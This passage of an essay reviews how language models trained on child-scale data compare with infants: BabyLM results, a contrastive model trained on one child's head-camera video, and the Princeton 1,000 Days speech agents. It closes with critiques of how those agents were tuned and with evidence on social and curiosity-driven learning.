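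Even the kind of language seems to matter little, although Bazin and colleagues describe its effect as mixed. GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words got the same BLiMP score whether the words came from conversations with children or from Wikipedia, but in Yang's experiments a more child-like mixture of text did better than Wikipedia.

They conclude from this record that small models have not refuted the poverty of the stimulus argument, because no model trained on 100 million words or fewer performs consistently at a human level. They add that this doesn't prove the need for innate grammar. Both conclusions seem right. Repeated passes through the training data and text written for adults give the models advantages that children lack, which makes the models' failures more telling.

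The other conclusion, that models and infants must learn in different ways, is less secure. It relies on the idea that a good model of an infant should respond to how child-like its input is. But BLiMP was designed to test adult grammar, and conversation and encyclopaedia articles could teach that equally well but differ in what they teach about everyday words. It is also uncertain how much children depend on speech addressed to them. Bazin and colleagues cite work on English-speaking children that found such speech important, but also a study of the Tsimane, forager-farmers whose children hear very little of it.

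### What a head camera recorded

BabyLM's text rarely shows what a word refers to. For *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (2024), Vong, Wang and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of video from a camera that one child sometimes wore between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The video covers about 1% of the child's waking hours in that period, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *Teaching AI to learn language like a human child*. People transcribed the speech in the recordings, which comes to roughly 250,000 words.

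The network turns each video frame into a list of numbers v and each transcribed utterance into a list u. Its objective is contrastive, meaning that it learns to tell which utterance goes with which frame. For frame i in a batch of pairs, the loss is:

loss = −log₂ [exp(vᵢ · uᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(vᵢ · uⱼ / τ)]

The sum runs over all the utterances in the batch, and τ is a constant that controls how sharply the scores separate them. Suppose a frame shows a ball, and the batch has four utterances. If "you want the ball?" scores 2 and the others score 0, the probability of the right utterance is 7.4/(7.4 + 3) = 0.71 and the loss is 0.49 bits. Raising the score to 4 reduces the loss to 0.08 bits. A second, corresponding term trains the network to choose the right frame for each utterance.

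This is self-supervised learning, much like the version of word2vec that separates real neighbours from random words. The pairs are unreliable because parents often talk about things that are out of view. But over many pairs, the word "ball" appears with balls more often than with anything else.

Vong's team then tested the model by giving it a word and four frames from the child's video, only one of which showed what the word named. Across 22 words, it chose the correct frame 61.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Answering 49% of the questions correctly and choosing at random on the rest would give the same score. CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million images and captions, scored about 67%. The model trained on the child's recordings was also tested on 64 words using photographs of unfamiliar objects against a plain background. It was right 34.7% of the time, so what it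 had learned was not limited to how one family's belongings looked.

PsyPost's *AI autonomously learns language through the experience of a single child* (2024) quotes the researchers as concluding that generic associative learning is enough for "breaking into early word learning", without the extra constraints that others had proposed. This conclusion is fair for some visible objects. But the transcripts gave the model words that were already separated and consistently spelled, and a test with four pictures can't show whether the model had learned anything about a ball beyond matching the word to a picture. The recordings also came from only one child, so it is unclear how typical the result is.

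### The First 1,000 Days

A team led by Uri Hasson at Princeton started a step earlier, with a learner that has to find words in sound. Cameras and microphones recorded 17 infants in 15 American homes for 12 to 14 hours a day (Raviv, Hasenfratz and colleagues, 2026, *The First 1,000 Days (1kD) Project*). The median home took part for 944 days, and the recordings total about 1.18 million hours. Families could have anything deleted, and each child will be able to delete everything at 18.

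Hasson's team has so far trained models on the speech around eight of the children, using 6 to 27 million words per child. The team released the results as a preprint in March 2026, and *Science* published the study that November, as Кузнецова–Фантони (2026) reported in *Нейросеть обучили по аудиозаписям тысячи дней из языковой среды младенцев*.

Each child has a separate model, which the researchers call a learning agent. It starts from random values and is trained on the child's days in order. Its encoder learns by filling in hidden stretches of sound, and assigns one of 512 codes to every 20 milliseconds of speech. The codes have no meaning before training. The decoder, a transformer, then predicts the next code from the ones before it. The agent thus applies the training objectives of both BERT and GPT to sound.

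At the end of each simulated day, the agent hears some earlier speech again, mostly from recent days. Hasson's team modelled this on the replay of memories during sleep. The amount of new speech rises from two hours a day in the early months to eight hours a day at 14 months. The decoder learns slowly at first so that the encoder's codes can stabilise.

The first agent learned from the home of a girl whom the researchers call Coral. By about 15 months of simulated time, it had codes that reliably corresponded to 38 of the 39 speech sounds of English. It lacked one only for the sound in the middle of "measure", which occurred too rarely. The agents for all eight children each learned 36 to 38 sounds.

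A word counts as learned once the agent has predicted it successfully 15 times. A prediction is successful if the agent's confidence stays high or rises through at least 90% of the word, in speech from a week it has not yet trained on. In "banana", for example, the sounds already heard must make the following ones predictable. Elman's network and Saffran's infants showed that predictability can mark out words in tiny artificial languages. Here it also marked out words in families' everyday talk, and the agents given the most speech learned thousands of them.

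The researchers compared each agent's vocabulary with the child's, using a standard checklist of 649 words on which parents marked those their child understood. They fitted a growth curve to each vocabulary and measured the number of days between the two curves reaching 10% of the list, 20%, and so on up to 90%. If a child reached 30% at 400 days and the agent at 420, the error at that point was 20 days. The average error across the eight children was 22 days. The children differed from each other by much more, reaching half of the list at ages from 12 to 22 months.

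### How much speech and repetition the agents needed

To see how much the amount of speech mattered, the team gave Coral's agent only part of each day's recordings.

| Share of daily speech | Result after 24 months |
|---|---|
| 10% (under an hour a day) | no checklist words |
| 30% (about 2.6 hours a day) | 80 of 649 words |
| 70% | about 90% of the words learned from all the speech |
| 100% (up to 8 hours a day) | nearly all 649 words |

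Halving the speech reduced the agent's learning of rarer words more than common ones. It learned only 19% as many words in total as it did with all of the speech, counting those not on the checklist.

The collapse at 10% does not necessarily contradict the head-camera study, in which 1% of a child's waking hours was enough to learn many words, because the tasks differed. Vong's model received written words and only had to connect them with pictures, whereas Coral's agent had to discover the speech sounds and the words as well. The two studies also measured success differently.

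Another possible reason is the number of parameter updates during training. Raviv and colleagues set a fixed number of updates per hour of speech, so unless they changed this setting, an agent with a tenth of the speech also made a tenth of the updates. They estimate that the encoder needs about 100,000 updates to become stable, and Coral's agent may not have reached that point. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of less speech from the effect of fewer updates.

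Repetition mattered just as much. Coral's agent learned almost no words when it heard each day's speech only once, and it still did poorly with up to five exposures. About 25 to 30 exposures were enough. Repetition also adds updates, so it may help for the same reason.

An infant's brain is unlikely to repeat speech on this scale. To reach 25 exposures, a child who hears eight hours of speech in a day would need another 24 × 8 = 192 hours of replay. Fitting that into 12 hours of sleep would require replaying speech without a break at 16 times its original speed. Replay in rats is faster than the original experience, but no recording of infants shows replay this extensive. More likely, gradient descent needs many small steps to learn what a child can pick up from fewer examples.

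### What the agents' success means

The close match with the children is less impressive because the researchers used each child's progress to set up that child's agent. They based the number of updates per hour on the age at which the child understood 50 words. They based the point at which the decoder began to learn quickly on the age at which the child knew half of the checklist. They then tried 25, 30, 35 and 40 exposures and kept the number that fitted the child best.

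Each growth curve has only two adjustable numbers, the age at the halfway point and the steepness. The researchers had tuned the agents to match the halfway age, and it matched closely. The steepness matched only in part, since the agents tended to start later and then learn faster than the children. The average error of 22 days therefore shows that researchers can tune an agent to follow a child's progress. Tuning the agents on a child's early months and then predicting the later ones would have given stronger evidence.

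According to Antipov (2026), in *ИИ прожил два года как ребёнок и не выучил ни слова*, agents with identical settings learned at almost the same pace, although the children did not. In this model, differences between the homes explain little of why one child learned words months before another, and adjustments to the agents' settings account for almost all of it.

Some of the comparison also rests on estimates. The parents' reports of which words their children understood ended at 16 months, so the researchers extended the children's curves from there. For three of the children, they had only 14 to 20 months' worth of speech, so they extended the agents' curves too.

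The speech was also much cleaner than what the children heard. The team transcribed the recordings automatically and had a speech synthesiser read the transcripts aloud in eight women's voices, one of which imitated the child's mother. This made the task easier by removing background noise and overlapping speech and by giving each word a fairly regular pronunciation, but it also removed the natural rhythm and intonation that might help an infant find words.

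The most important limit is that the agent learned to predict the sounds of words without learning their meanings. Parents reported that their child *understood* "banana", but the agent had never encountered a banana, and it would have passed the test equally well if every word in the house had been meaningless. The study is still good evidence that ordinary speech contains enough regularity for a general learner to find most English speech sounds and thousands of word forms, without labels or built-in knowledge of English. A child could use the same regularities but would still have to learn what the words mean.

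### Other people and the child's own choices

Recordings and text also leave out the way people respond to a child. In 2003 Patricia Kuhl and colleagues had Mandarin speakers read and play with nine-month-old American infants in 12 sessions of about 25 minutes. The infants came to distinguish two Mandarin sounds about as well as infants in Taiwan did. Infants who instead watched or listened to recordings of the same speakers showed no measurable learning. The Princeton agents did learn speech sounds from recordings alone, though they had thousands of hours and Kuhl's infants had about five. Recordings therefore contain the information needed to learn speech sounds, but infants seem to make much better use of it when someone is with them.

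Children also influence what they learn. Katarina Begus and colleagues reported in 2014 that 16-month-olds learned more when an adult responded to the object they pointed at than when the adult showed them a different one. A child who points at a dog and hears "dog" gets the word just when it is useful. As Hernandez-Garcia argued, the answer works much like a label. But the child has chosen the example, which a model can't do in pretraining.

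Caroline Rowland of the Max Planck Institute and colleagues built their 2025 account of language learning around differences like these. One of those colleagues, Gert Westermann, says in Lancaster University's *Why toddlers are better than AI at learning language* that children find learning language easy because they "take an active role in their learning". The psychologist Alison Gopnik has long argued more broadly that language models pass on what people have already discovered, while children discover things by experiment. In *What Children Can Do and AI Can't*, Gopnik (2026) uses several stories, including one about a digital child, to explain what AI still lacks.

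So far, there is little evidence of how much of the data gap such activity could close. *Scientists made robots curious like toddlers, and it helped them learn language* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a simulated robot at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology that learned language twice as fast when its designers gave it a form of curiosity. It also made playful detours and toddler-like mistakes in grammar. But the robot's task was far simpler than learning English, and a twofold gain is tiny beside a 100,000-fold gap. Hasson's team plans to add video to the recordings and eventually to build an agent that can act, which would test more directly whether seeing and exploring reduce the amount of speech a learner needs.
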